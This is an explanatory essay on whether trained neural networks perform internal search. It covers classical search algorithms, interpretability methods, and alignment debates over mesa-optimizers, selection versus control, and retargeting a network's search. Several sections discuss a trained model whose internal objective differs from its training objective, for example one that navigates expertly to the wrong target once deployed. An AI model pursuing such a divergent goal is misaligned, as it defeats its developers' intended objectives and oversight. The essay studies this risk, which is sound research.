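# What counts as "search" inside a learned system: heuristics, approximate search and compressed planning

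## What search means in classical AI, and why neural networks raise the question

In artificial intelligence, search means examining possible courses of action until one is found that reaches the goal. Route planners search through roads, and chess engines search through moves. It is clear that these programs search, because programmers wrote the search routines. It is harder to tell whether a neural network searches, because it is trained on data and programmers do not write out its steps. Some networks play board games or solve puzzles well even though their designers gave them no search routine. Researchers disagree on whether such a network searches internally or only applies rules it learned in training. They also disagree on what would settle the question, since no existing definition of search classifies all the hard cases. Several arguments about the risks of advanced AI depend on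 whether networks search internally.

### States, actions and the frontier

The online textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* treats a search problem as a graph, a set of nodes connected by one-way arcs. Each node is a state, and each arc is an action that leads from one state to another. The textbook's section *3.2 State Spaces* defines a state as containing the information needed to predict an action's effects and check whether the goal has been met. In one example, a video game agent moves around a grid, burns fuel and has to collect four coins. The state consists of the agent's position, the fuel left and a true-or-false entry for each coin. It omits details that don't affect the problem, such as the colour of the floor.

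The goal is a test that returns true or false for any state, and a solution is a sequence of actions from the start state to a state that passes the test. The search space is the set of options a procedure chooses from. Here the options are states and the paths through them; in other settings they may be whole plans or constraints on a plan. The branching factor is the number of options available at each step. If it is b everywhere and no two paths meet, there are bⁿ nodes n steps from the start. This growth is why search takes so much computation.

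*3.4 A Generic Searching Algorithm* reduces many classical methods to one loop. The program keeps a frontier, the list of states it has reached but not yet expanded, each with the path that led there. It takes one entry off the list and tests it against the goal. If the test fails, the program expands the entry by adding every state reachable from it in one action to the frontier, then repeats the loop. Breadth-first search, depth-first search and A* differ only in which entry they take next.

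The textbook applies all three to one small map, which makes them easy to compare. A delivery robot starts at A and has to reach G. From A it can go to B, C or D. B leads to E, which is a dead end, and to F, which leads to D. C leads through J to G, and D leads through H to G.

### Four classical algorithms

**Breadth-first search** stores the frontier as a queue and always expands the oldest entry. On the map, it works through the one-step paths, then the two-step paths, and returns A–C–J–G. If a solution exists, the method finds one with the fewest possible steps, according to *3.5 Uninformed Search Strategies*. That solution may not be the fastest route. A–D–H–G also has three steps and takes less travel time, but it joined the queue later.

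This guarantee requires a lot of memory. With a branching factor of 3 and a goal ten steps down, breadth-first search can generate 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,573 nodes, two thirds of them on the last level. This count assumes that the program tests each node for the goal as soon as it generates it. A program that waits until it expands a node can generate nearly the whole of the next level before it finds the goal. *Problem solving and search* (2010), a set of university lecture slides, gives the formula for this second case, which brings the total in this example to 265,717. The slides also calculate that a machine that generates nodes at 100 megabytes per second, and keeps them all, fills 8.64 terabytes in a day.

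**Depth-first search** stores the frontier as a stack and expands the newest entry. It follows one path to the end before trying another, and at a dead end it backtracks to the most recent alternative. On the map it goes to B and then E, finds nothing there, and continues from F through D and H to G. The resulting route takes five steps, although a three-step route exists. The search needs to store only the current path and the untried neighbours of the nodes along it. In the ten-step example, that is 11 nodes on the path and at most 20 siblings, or about 31 nodes at a time, compared with 88,573.

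Depth-first search saves memory, but not necessarily time. If the goal lies on the last branch, it still works through the entire tree. In a finite tree it will find a solution if there is one, though not necessarily a short one. On a version of the map where the robot can go back from F to B, the program can move between the two forever. Iterative deepening avoids both problems by running depth-first search with a limit of one step, then two, then three, and so on, starting over each time. It finds a path with the fewest steps while using little memory, and at a branching factor of 3 the repetition adds only about 50% more work.

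None of these methods takes any account of where the goal is. **A\*** (pronounced "A-star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, adds a heuristic. In classical AI this word means an estimate that guides a search: a function h(n) that approximates the cost of getting from node n to the goal. A* stores the frontier in order of

f(p) = cost(p) + h(p),

the cost of path p so far plus the estimate for the rest, and expands the path with the lowest total. In the worked example in *3.6 Informed (Heuristic) Search*, the opening moves score 7 for B, 10 for D and 12 for C. The program expands B, runs into the dead end at E (where the estimate was badly wrong), tries F, and turns to D once the path through F has risen to 13. It returns A–D–H–G at a cost of 11. It never expands C, because no route through C can cost less than 12.

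A* returns a lowest-cost path if each node has a limited number of neighbours, every step costs more than some fixed positive amount, and h never overestimates. The main step of the proof shows that A* cannot return a worse solution. Let c be the lowest cost of any solution. Until A* finds a solution with cost c, some path on the frontier is the beginning of one, and that path's f is at most c because h never overestimates. A worse solution has an f equal to its own full cost, which is more than c, so it cannot come off the frontier first.

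How much work A* saves depends on the heuristic. The program has to expand every path whose f is below c, and a higher h makes that set smaller, as long as h does not overestimate. If h were exact at every node, the set would be empty and A* would expand only paths that lie on a best route. With a poor heuristic, the frontier can grow exponentially, as it does in breadth-first search. The standard way to get a heuristic is to solve an easier version of the problem, such as one in which the robot can pass through walls, and use the cost of that solution as the estimate. Programmers often store these results in a table, so the estimate that guides one search may be the saved output of an earlier one.

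None of this is feasible for large games. A chess player has about 35 legal moves on average, and a Go player about 250. Looking ten moves ahead in chess already gives about 2.8 million billion sequences. One remedy, described in *On Monte-Carlo tree search for deterministic games with alternate moves* (2017), is to cut the tree at a fixed depth, estimate the values of the positions there, and work backwards, assuming each side picks its best move. **Monte Carlo tree search** (MCTS) samples sequences of moves instead. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) credits it with spectacular success in computer Go.

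MCTS stores a tree of positions, with an average score and a visit count for each, and it builds the tree one node at a time. *Ensemble UCT Needs High Exploitation* (2015) sets out the cycle. Starting from the current position, the program descends through the stored tree by a selection rule until it comes to the edge. There it adds a new position. It then plays random moves to the end of the game, notes the result, and passes the score back up the path, updating the average and the count at every node. The usual selection rule, UCT, comes from Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, who published it in 2006. In the notation of *Convex Regularization in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020), the program picks the action a in state s with the highest value of

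Q(s, a) + ε √( log N(s) / N(s, a) ),

where Q is the average score of the action so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, N(s, a) is the number of times the program has tried the action there, and ε sets the weight of exploration. Suppose the program has tried move X 90 times with an average of 0.6 and move Y 10 times with an average of 0.5. With ε at 1, X scores 0.83 and Y scores 1.18, so the program looks at Y next, despite its lower average. As the visits to Y add up its bonus shrinks, and unless its results improve the program returns to X.

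UCT guarantees that the probability of picking a wrong move at the root approaches zero as the number of simulations grows. The guarantee doesn't cover the move chosen after any particular number of simulations, and *Bayesian optimization for backpropagation in Monte-Carlo tree search* (2020) notes that convergence can be slow when a good move leads to a position where all but one of the replies are poor. However, a user can stop the program at any time and still get a usable move.

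Many newer versions drop the random playout. In the neural variants that *Beyond Games* (2023) reviews, the program estimates the value of a new position, possibly with a neural network, and passes the estimate up the tree. When a network supplies the estimate, it is one part of a search whose tree, counts and selection rule are still ordinary, readable code. The disputed case is a system whose code contains only a network, so any search would have to happen inside the network.

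### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them according to its weights, applies a simple fixed function and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers that the layers produce for a particular input. A forward pass is one run from input to output. In an ordinary network, it goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can carry out in sequence. A recurrent network feeds some of its activations back in at the next step, so the same layers run again on their own results. Language models can also extend a computation with a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that the model writes before its answer. Each new word becomes part of the input for the next forward pass.

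A network that plays a game usually computes a policy, a value function or both. A policy maps a situation to an action. The 2010 lecture slides give a simple policy for a vacuum-cleaner robot, which moves right and sucks up any dirt it finds there. A value function estimates how good a state is for reaching the goal. Both terms describe inputs and outputs without specifying the computation that connects them, so a policy can be a table of stored answers or a program that reruns A* every turn. In the debate about networks, people therefore also use "heuristic" in a second sense, to mean a learned rule that maps a situation to an answer, as the opposite of search.

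In a conventional program, you can find a search by reading the source code and locating, for example, a queue and the line that picks its next entry. A trained network has only unlabeled weights and activations, often billions of them. If it keeps something like a frontier, that frontier may not be a list or be stored in one place. Researchers therefore have to define in advance what pattern of computation would count as a search. The classical algorithms share too few mechanisms to supply that definition. Breadth-first search uses no heuristic estimates, A* depends on them, and MCTS keeps no queue.

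*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) set the terms of the present debate. It defines an optimizer as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective the system represents explicitly, and it calls a trained model that meets this definition a mesa-optimizer. Alignment researchers cared because a network that searches has its own criterion for choosing among options, and nobody sets that criterion directly. That criterion may agree with the training objective on every training example but differ from it in a new situation, where the network would then competently pursue the wrong goal.

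Some neural networks search by design. Evan Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, a game-playing network whose layers include a tree search over an internal representation of states. Whether networks without built-in search learn to do it is an open question, and their behavior is poor evidence either way. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger argued that a model that searches and one that relies on a collection of heuristics can produce identical results throughout training and still behave differently afterwards. The model's objective can be just as hard to infer from its behavior. In his example, a network is trained on small mazes that all have a green arrow at the exit, then given larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. It may fail to find its way at all, go to the exit, or navigate expertly to the arrow, and its behavior in training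 is consistent with all three outcomes.

Filan objected that training selects mostly on behaviour, so behaviour should be easier to predict than internal structure. Hubinger accepted the premise but replied that when two models behave alike on all the training data, the training method's bias towards some internal structures over others determines which model it produces. Reasoning about that bias requires knowing what the structures are. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the difference between searching and applying heuristics is clear enough to look for.

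Researchers who do look inside rely largely on two methods. One is the probe, a small model trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. For example, to study a network that walks through mazes, a researcher could record its activations in several thousand mazes, note which square it occupies five moves later in each, and train a probe to predict that square from the activations. If the probe also does well on mazes it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about the future position. This is only a correlation, and the network may not use that information. The position five moves ahead depends heavily on where the nearby walls are, which the network has to represent in any case, and a powerful enough probe could work out the rest by itself.

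A causal intervention tests whether the network uses the information that a probe finds. The researcher leaves the maze unchanged but alters the activations while the network is running, for example by replacing the pattern that the probe decodes as a path to the left with the pattern for a path to the right. If the network then turns right, and changes of similar size elsewhere have no such effect, the information helps produce the move. This is much stronger evidence of use than a probe gives, but it does not show whether the network generated several paths and compared them or arrived at a single path directly. Whether arriving at a path directly would count as search depends on the definition.

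## Search as generating and evaluating candidates

On the narrowest view in this debate, a system searches only if it generates several candidates, evaluates them and returns one that did well, so a network that arrives at one path directly has not searched. The classical search algorithms all meet this requirement, even breadth-first search, whose only evaluation is the goal test. Researchers can check whether a network meets it by looking for representations of several options, a score for each, and a step where the scores determine the output.

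### The 2019 definition

Hubinger and colleagues give the usual statement of this view. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of outputs, policies, plans, strategies or similar things for elements that score high on an explicitly represented objective.

Whether a system searches "internally" depends on the algorithm it runs, not on how good its results are. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no algorithm. Its designer searched among possible tools for the job. Similarly, training optimizes image classifiers to make few errors, but the classifiers do not generally optimize anything when they label a picture.

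The system also needs a search space. A table that stores a separate answer for every input has no alternatives to consider when it runs, and according to the paper, such a model can never be a mesa-optimizer.

To search, a system must examine alternatives, not just have them available. Suppose the task is to find the x that makes (x − 3)² + 2 as small as possible. One program tries 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, gets 11, 6, 3, 2 and 3, and returns x = 3. Another sets the derivative, 2(x − 3), to zero and solves for x = 3. The programs have the same objective and give the same answer, but only the first examines alternatives, so on the narrow view only the first searches. The paper does not discuss such a case, and a broader reading of "searching" could include algebra.

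The objective clause excludes a program that generates routes and returns one at random, and requiring the objective to be explicit excludes much more. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the mesa-objective, the criterion a system uses to choose, from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from its actions. Anything has a behavioural objective if trivial ones count, such as "1 for doing what it does, 0 for anything else" for a bottle cap. Only a system that contains a criterion and chooses by it has a mesa-objective. The OpenAI Five agents, which OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, clearly play to win. But on AXRP, Hubinger guessed that they have no very coherent mesa-objective, and thought they probably relied on many heuristics and little search.

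The paper concedes that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer", which makes it hard to check whether a given model is one. It also assumes that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though it acknowledges in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one.

### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to the paper, alignment researcher Abram Demski argues that people use "optimizer" for two kinds of things and that the paper's definition covers only one of them.

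He calls the first cluster selection. His prototypical example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that can construct any option in the search space, such as a set of network weights, and get direct feedback on how good it is. It repeats this many times, then outputs one choice. Trying one option does not change how good the others are, and only the final output matters. The simplest selector is a filter, which makes a single pass over the items, keeping some and rejecting others.

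The second cluster is control, and a heat-seeking missile is the typical example. The missile uses sensor readings to adjust its course, but it flies only one path and cannot go back to try another. Each adjustment affects both the result and the remaining options.

The difference between selection and control matters when measuring how much optimization took place. Hubinger and colleagues count optimization in bits, the number of times a process cuts the search space in half. A program that scores 1,024 plans and returns the best has halved the space ten times, so it has done ten bits of optimization. The missile's other flight paths never existed, so an analyst has to decide which ones to include and what an unguided missile would have done. This is a good argument for the narrow view, because the alternatives are part of the process only in selection.

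Demski arranges five examples by how much they resemble agents:

- A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or moving parts.
- A thermostat senses the temperature and corrects it.
- A plant is like a very complex thermostat, with no target stored in any one place.
- A guided missile may have a simple model of the world and an explicit target, but it probably steers by formula.
- A chess program considers a great many moves and evaluates each one.

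Only the chess program meets the 2019 definition. It is also a controller, since it has to play each real game well and cannot take moves back. It runs a selection process to choose each move. Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before this stage. The missile is the awkward case because it can represent a goal and work out how to reach it, but has no "goal" in the 2019 sense.

One of the 2019 paper's co-authors replied that he had favoured selection because selectors should behave more coherently in unfamiliar situations. Given a very different input, a selector still picks whatever scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. He had little confidence in this argument. He would have preferred a purely behavioural distinction, because behaviour causes the damage, but he and his co-authors had not found one. Demski pointed out a practical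 problem with leaving the missile out. A training method that prevented internal search by penalizing the computation it uses might still allow a network that pursued a bad goal by formula.

Demski has no formal definition of the two clusters, and he tests three possible dividing lines. The first is the quality of feedback. Selectors can often evaluate an option fully before they choose it, while controllers learn the full outcome too late to change it. As evaluations take more resources, selection gradually becomes control, because a process that cannot evaluate any options has to commit to one and make it a good one. But feedback quality does not fully separate the two, since chess programs are selectors that never get a perfect evaluation of a move, and a thermostat with a perfect sensor is still a controller.

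A process is not necessarily selection just because its earlier choices do not affect later ones. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines whose average payouts are fixed but unknown. Pulling a lever does not change the machines, but Demski still calls this control because the gambler wins or loses something on every pull.

That suggests a third dividing line, between processes where only the end result matters and processes where every step does. He considers this the best of the three, but it puts natural selection under control, because evolution has no final output and every generation has to survive. He is sure it belongs under selection. He ends by suggesting that "selection" and "control" may describe two kinds of analysis. One can study a chess program as a selector, by looking at its search tree, or as a controller, by looking at its results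 against opponents.

Selection and control are also nested inside each other. A search has to decide which option to evaluate next, and this is a control problem because each evaluation uses computing time that the program cannot get back. In Monte Carlo tree search, the UCT rule makes that decision. One system can contain a controller that steers a selector, with both inside a larger controller, so anyone looking for "the search" in a network has to specify the level they mean.

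### Counting the candidates

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov argues that ordinary training is unlikely to produce internal search. He uses "search" for a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one, which he identifies with Demski's selection. He treats this narrow view as a matter of degree, so a process is more search-like the more candidates it considers. His central examples are gradient descent and A*, and his central counterexample is a thermostat.

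The thermostat does not search, because it never compares two options. It reads 18 degrees, compares this with a target of 20 and turns the heater on. It may store its target explicitly, and so satisfy that clause of the 2019 definition. A small change would make it a borderline case. Suppose it predicted the temperature ten minutes ahead with the heater on and with the heater off, then chose the action that came closer to 20. It would then meet every clause of the 2019 definition, though the room might feel exactly the same. With only two candidates, it would still be close to the bottom of Vendrov's scale.

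Monte Carlo tree search is at the other end. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, combines this kind of search with a trained network, and according to Vendrov it considers tens of thousands of positions before a move. Everyone in the debate accepts that this is search, but there is disagreement about whether AlphaZero's policy network still searches when it chooses moves without the tree. Vendrov expected that it does not, but he was unsure because the network is trained to imitate the results of a search. A participant in the discussion under his essay answered that it "definitely performs search". Vendrov then explained that by search he meant behaving as if iterating over solutions, especially on inputs unlike the training data, rather than literally iterating over them. Hubinger and colleagues had rejected this behavioural test, so people who define search by candidates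 disagree on whether a system must actually generate them.

Gradient descent is harder to place than its status as a central example suggests. It starts with some weights w, computes the slope of the loss L (the measure of error) with respect to each weight, and takes a small step downhill:

w ← w − η∇L(w),

where η sets the size of the step. Each new set of weights is a candidate, and training goes through a very large number of them. But the method does not generate a batch and pick the winner. It uses the slope at one candidate to construct the next, and in its plain form it returns the last one it reached, whether or not that was the best. John Wentworth, a researcher who defines search by the range of problems a method can solve, objected that almost none of the work in gradient descent comes from directly evaluating the consequences of actions. Vendrov replied that on realistic problems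 it still evaluates the objective on millions of candidates.

The number matters because engineers could build a few steps of gradient descent into a network's forward pass. Vendrov said he would not call five steps over a billion parameters very search-like, because they would supply only a tiny fraction of the optimization. The rest would come from whatever produced the starting point and the error signal. For example, if the whole process narrows the options by 40 bits and the starting point accounts for 37, the five steps add three.

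This criterion differs from the number of candidates, and the two can conflict. If a game program's network already ranks the best move first in nearly every position, a tree search over 10,000 positions will rarely change the move. The program evaluates many candidates, but the search contributes little to the choice. By Vendrov's count, A* becomes less search-like when given a better heuristic, because it expands fewer nodes, even though its code is the same. He accepts this, and describes an infinitely efficient search as simply optimal control, which never considers a worse action.

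Natural selection would rank very high on a count of candidates, since evolution has tried an enormous number of organisms, but it does less well on the other tests. One commenter found that only one of Demski's four features, direct feedback on each option, clearly applied. Evolution can only modify existing organisms, its earlier products make up much of the environment in which later ones compete, and it has no final output. Demski's essay answers the first point, since many ordinary search algorithms also make only small changes, but the other two are sound. Evolution is also hard to fit to the 2019 definition, because nothing in nature stores and consults a fitness function. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as an optimizer that produced human brains, but they call this an analogy and do not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

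Wentworth's *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) adds that evolution samples only a small part of the space of possible DNA sequences, and so does not really search that space. As a test for search, this would exclude too much, because a Go program also samples a tiny fraction of the possible games. His more general point, that an objectively defined search space exists only in a model, is better. The space of all DNA sequences is a biologist's description, and evolution does not contain a list of them.

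### What is one candidate?

The number of candidates a search evaluates depends on what counts as one candidate. On the delivery robot's map, A* uses a single number, C's score of 12, to rule out every route through C. This could count as evaluating one candidate or as many as there are routes through C. Vendrov's five steps of gradient descent raise the same problem. Each step computes a slope for each of the billion parameters, which estimates the effects of a billion separate small changes, so the total could be five candidates or five billion.

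Measuring optimization in bits avoids part of this problem, because the result depends on how far a process narrows the options and not on how it groups them. Twenty yes-or-no questions that each rule out half of the remaining options can single out one in 1,048,576, even if the person asking never considers any option individually. But a stored answer can narrow the options just as far, so the number of bits cannot show whether a search took place.

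Parallel computation creates the opposite problem, because it can make candidates too easy to find. The last layer of a typical chess policy network assigns a number to every possible move at once, and the program plays the legal move with the highest number. If assigning a number counts as evaluation, every such network evaluates about 35 candidates in an average position, and we can no longer distinguish search from heuristics. Defenders of the narrow view need a stricter sense of "evaluate". Vendrov offers one in the discussion, describing the search-like end of his scale as enumerating actions and evaluating their consequences. The number for a move would then have to come from a prediction of what happens after it. This stricter sense is reasonable, but to count candidates we would then have to answer the harder question of whether a network has predicted a consequence or only learned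 which moves tend to be good.

### Must the objective be explicit?

An explicit objective seems to be a separate requirement from search, since the thermostat stores a goal without searching and natural selection tries out options without storing a goal. It is also hard to say what "explicit" means. In the AXRP interview, Filan described a badly written maze program in which a variable named "my_utility" holds a function that favours the longest path. Another variable, "my_maximizer", holds a routine that minimizes, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's objective is the negative of the stored function, and that someone who could read the variable names but not the code behind them would get it wrong. The objective therefore depends on both the stored function and how the rest of the program uses it.

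Filan then argued that because real optimizers are imperfect, an analyst seems to have to either trust the label or take the objective to be whatever the program in fact optimized. The second option makes the mesa-objective hard to distinguish from the behavioural one. Hubinger replied that the term applies only to models in which one can describe a relatively coherent search and objective, and that many models don't qualify. This limit is fair, but it leaves the doubtful models unclassified. A more workable reading would require only some component whose output ranks the candidates. A chess program that scores positions with a neural network would then qualify, even though nobody could write down the criteria behind its scores.

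### Human problem-solving

Wentworth objected to counting candidates mainly because it gives the wrong result for people. Someone working on a hard problem spends most of the time on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and little on particular solutions. Vendrov accepted this description. He estimated that people directly evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities, and concluded that their reasoning is "not very search-like". He compared this reasoning with Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves a system of linear equations by rearranging them, without evaluating any possibilities. He found it strange to call that a search.

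The answer is consistent, but if human thought is not search, then showing that networks do not search would be little evidence about whether they can do what people do. Another participant argued that a bundle of heuristics could not have built steam engines without a long process of evolutionary trial and error, which people did not need. Vendrov disputed how much of human success comes from individual reasoning and gave more weight to language and imitation, which let people accumulate knowledge, but even if he is right, somebody had to work out the first design.

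On AXRP, Hubinger takes a different view, although his definition also requires search. He says that people clearly search at least some of the time, when they compare long-term strategies, but that searching over every muscle movement would take far too much computation. Perhaps heuristics handle most actions and deliberate search revises the heuristics. He therefore counts humans as mesa-optimizers, but "relatively non-central" ones.

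The estimate of a few dozen also depends on counting whole solutions. An engineer who has to choose a boiler, a piston and a valve, with ten options for each, has 1,000 possible designs. If the parts do not affect one another, she can find the best design by evaluating the 30 options separately and then checking one complete design. She has evaluated 30 candidates if we count parts, but only one if we count complete designs. Breaking a problem into parts is one of the abilities that make people good at solving problems, so a measure that ranks them lower for using it measures their ability poorly.

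Wentworth proposed replacing selection and control with a distinction between searching in a model and searching in the world. In his example, someone looks through a pile of rocks for the heaviest one that does not exceed a reference weight. They can search in the world by comparing the rocks one at a time on a balance, or search in a model by weighing them all first, putting the numbers in a spreadsheet and running the same comparisons there. Adam Shimi, who reviewed Demski's essay, welcomed the distinction in a comment on Wentworth's essay but said that it still did not explain what "search" means. He thought it led back to selection and control, which cause much of the confusion because both look like search and are hard to reconcile.

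This complaint is justified for neural networks. Demski and Vendrov explain search as trying options and evaluating them, which is clear when a program keeps a list of options and a score for each. But if a researcher finds three routes in a network's activations, one represented more strongly than the others, they cannot tell from this definition whether the network evaluated all three or merely recognized one.

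## Search as solving any problem it is given

In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), John Wentworth describes a general-purpose search as a process that takes in a goal or problem from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves or solves it. This definition puts no limits on what happens between input and output, so applying it does not require counting candidates. A researcher who finds three routes in a network's activations does not have to decide whether the network compared them or recognized one. She can change the goal and check whether the network produces a good plan for the new one.

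The best argument for this definition is that it fits people. Wentworth's example is a man called Benito, whose job over a couple of years included building a prototype of an office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. Nobody had trained him for each task separately, but he had a general ability to make plans for goals that other people gave him. This kind of thinking ranks low on Vendrov's scale. But because a network that can plan for almost any goal can also plan well for the wrong one, it is the kind that matters most to the argument about mesa-optimizers.

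### A shopping trip

Wentworth wrote the essay after he found that people who doubted one of his proposals pictured search differently than he did. They imagined what he calls "babble and prune", in which a system generates complete candidate plans, discards the bad ones and repeats. He denies that people usually plan this way.

Someone planning a trip to the grocery store has a dozen stores around town to choose from, so she can leave that choice until later. Her calendar is nearly full, so she looks for a free slot first. Then she remembers that frozen food has to go straight into the freezer, which means shopping just before she goes home, probably late in the day. Once she has a time, she picks a store near wherever she will be. She never lists whole trips and compares them. Her calendar rules out most trips at once, whatever the store or route, and she can ignore details such as the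 space in the car until she has settled the important parts.

Wentworth thinks the classical algorithms also look little like babble and prune. A*, for example, solves smaller problems on the way from A to G, rather than generating complete routes and throwing most of them away. Each entry on its frontier is a partial route, such as a path from A to D, which the program reuses when it extends the path to H. The heuristic then estimates how far it is from H to G. A complete route appears only at the end. Vendrov agrees with Wentworth about what A* does but describes it differently, counting the nodes as candidates.

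Leon Lang, a commenter on the essay, doubted that babbling disappears when a planner breaks up the problem. Chess players do sometimes list possible moves and evaluate them. The software behind an app that shows which stores are open has to go through a database of stores, even though the app seems to require no guessing. Wentworth replied that babbling is fine for a small subproblem. It becomes hopeless as the number of decisions grows, because solutions then make up a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so most of the work is in reducing a big problem to small ones. This is a good answer, but it means that a general-purpose search may still contain a lot of guessing and checking.

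### Relaxing a problem

Wentworth proposes problem relaxation as a way to speed up methods that work on many kinds of problem. Such methods seem bound to be slow because they cannot rely on special knowledge of any one kind. In problem relaxation, the program drops one or more constraints and uses the easier problem to get a heuristic for the original. This is the standard way of getting heuristics for A*.

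Suppose a robot is in a maze on a square grid. It can move one square at a time north, south, east or west, and the exit is three squares east and four squares north. The shortest route around the walls takes 11 steps, but the program doesn't know this yet. It calculates an estimate as follows:

1. It drops the rule against crossing walls and the rule that the robot must move along the grid.
2. It solves what is left. The best route is now a straight line, with a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5.
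3. It restores both rules and runs A* on the real maze, with 5 as the value of h for this square. It calculates h in the same way for every other square it reaches.

The estimate is much too low, but the program can use it to identify which squares are roughly in the right direction. If the program drops only the rule about walls, the robot still has to move along the grid, and the estimate rises to 3 + 4 = 7. This is closer to 11, so A* will usually have less of the maze to explore. In general, dropping fewer constraints gives a better estimate but makes the relaxed problem harder to solve.

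Relaxation also guarantees that the estimate is never too high. Every legal route through the real maze is still legal when a constraint is dropped, so the shortest relaxed route cannot be longer than the shortest real one. A* needs this condition on h to guarantee that it returns a shortest path.

A program that receives a problem as a list of constraints can drop some of them and solve the rest, whether the problem is a maze or a diary. For a road trip, ignoring the roads gives the straight-line distance between towns. For the shopping trip, ignoring everything except the calendar gives a list of free slots. Wentworth calls both results heuristics, a broader use of the term than in A*, where a heuristic is a numerical estimate. He calls the procedure that produces them a generator of heuristics. With such a generator, a general-purpose search can solve a particular problem efficiently without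 having stored rules for it in advance.

The difficulty is choosing which constraints to drop. If the program drops both the walls and the rule that the robot can only move to a neighbouring square, the robot can jump straight to the exit. The estimate is then one step from everywhere and gives no guidance. Lang made the related point that "relax the problem" is not a clear instruction unless the system already represents problems in a suitable way. Relaxation does prove, as Wentworth argues, that general methods for generating heuristics exist, but people chose which constraints to drop in the standard examples, and a network would have to learn to choose them.

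### Retargeting the search

Wentworth thinks the key property of a general-purpose search is that it is retargetable, meaning that it can pursue a different goal when only the goal specification changes. Researchers can test for this by changing the goal specification and leaving everything else alone. The delivery robot's search passes because a programmer can replace "is this G?" with "is this H?" and keep the same loop. Gradient descent also passes, since it can reduce many different measures of error. A stored list of turns from A to G fails. The test is harder to run on a network that plays chess, which receives a position as input but no goal. If the network has a goal specification, researchers have to find it in the activations or weights before they can change it.

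Wentworth proposed using this property to align AI systems. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he assumes that training gives a future system an internal concept of something people would want it to aim for, such as what the user intends, and that the system develops a retargetable internal search. Researchers would then find the concept and the search process, and rewire the search so that the concept becomes its goal. Wentworth called this "Just Retarget the Search".

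He argues that retargeting the search would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a trained system's own objective differs from the one it was trained on, because researchers would set the objective directly. They would still have to choose the right objective, and he does not think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that they would have to retarget the system repeatedly during training, before its search is fully formed. He suggests that if one of the assumptions is false, the system might not be very dangerous anyway, but this holds only if dangerous systems need a retargetable search, which is disputed. In *The Plan* (2023), retargeting the search was still part of what he called his median happy trajectory.

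In an exchange reprinted in *Highlights* (2023), Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, doubted that the systems people care about would search in this way, because searching takes much more computation than applying heuristics. A model limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten plans, or a million, but then the result depends mostly on how it comes up with those plans, and changing the goal may not change how it does so.

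Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to equate search with brute force, and asked him about A*. Shah answered that A* supports his objection. To retarget an A* search, you have to change the heuristic as well as the goal, because a good heuristic is very specific to both the setting and the goal. It is not clear how anyone would do this, even if they knew exactly what goal they wanted.

The tree search in the chess program Stockfish, for example, would work for another goal, such as keeping as many pawns as possible. But its rules for judging positions and its stored endgame results are about who is likely to win. If Stockfish used these old heuristics with the new goal, it would look at the wrong moves.

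Wentworth replied that relaxation can generate new heuristics automatically, and that many heuristics depend on the environment but not on the goal. For example, straight-line distance works for any two points in a maze. Similarly, a busy person can plan meetings, workouts and vacations by first looking for a free slot, although this would be less useful to someone with plenty of time. Wentworth explains that the same heuristics work for different goals because those goals share constraints. Physics, the law and limited money restrict nearly everything a person might want to do, and the same few constraints tend to be the tightest.

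This reply is convincing for similar goals. Straight-line distance helps a robot reach any exit, but it helps little if the new goal is to visit every square once. The robot then needs a different heuristic, so retargeting works only if the system can generate one.

Shah then distinguished two systems that Wentworth might have in mind. The first *is* an A* search. It has a fixed goal, a model of the world and a set of high-level actions, and it carries out the first step of whatever plan it finds. Because the goal is fixed, Shah saw no reason for training to avoid heuristics that work for that goal alone. The second system *calls* A* as a subroutine. It chooses a subgoal, formulates it as a search problem with a suitable heuristic, runs the search and acts on the result. This search is general, but another part of the system chooses what to search for. Retargeting the subroutine would leave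 that part unchanged, and Shah could not see what the system's mesa-objective would be.

Wentworth said he meant something close to the system with a subroutine, except that most of the subgoals come from the search itself. A search for a way to buy groceries calls the same process to find a free slot, and again to find a store. He expects the process to accept many different goals because otherwise it could not solve its own subproblems. Researchers would change only the outermost call, for instance from "buy groceries" to "buy a birthday present", and the search would then set new subgoals as needed.

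Shah accepted that a trained network could plausibly have this structure, and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expected real systems to be tuned to the domains they were trained on, with search playing a smaller role. Wentworth thought that researchers who could read and edit an adult's brain could basically retarget the person's search, though the result would pursue a single goal in a way that people normally do not. Shah thought they could not. Benito took on new goals in his job while keeping his other motives, so his case is evidence that people can take on new goals, but weaker evidence that anyone could replace a person's outermost goal.

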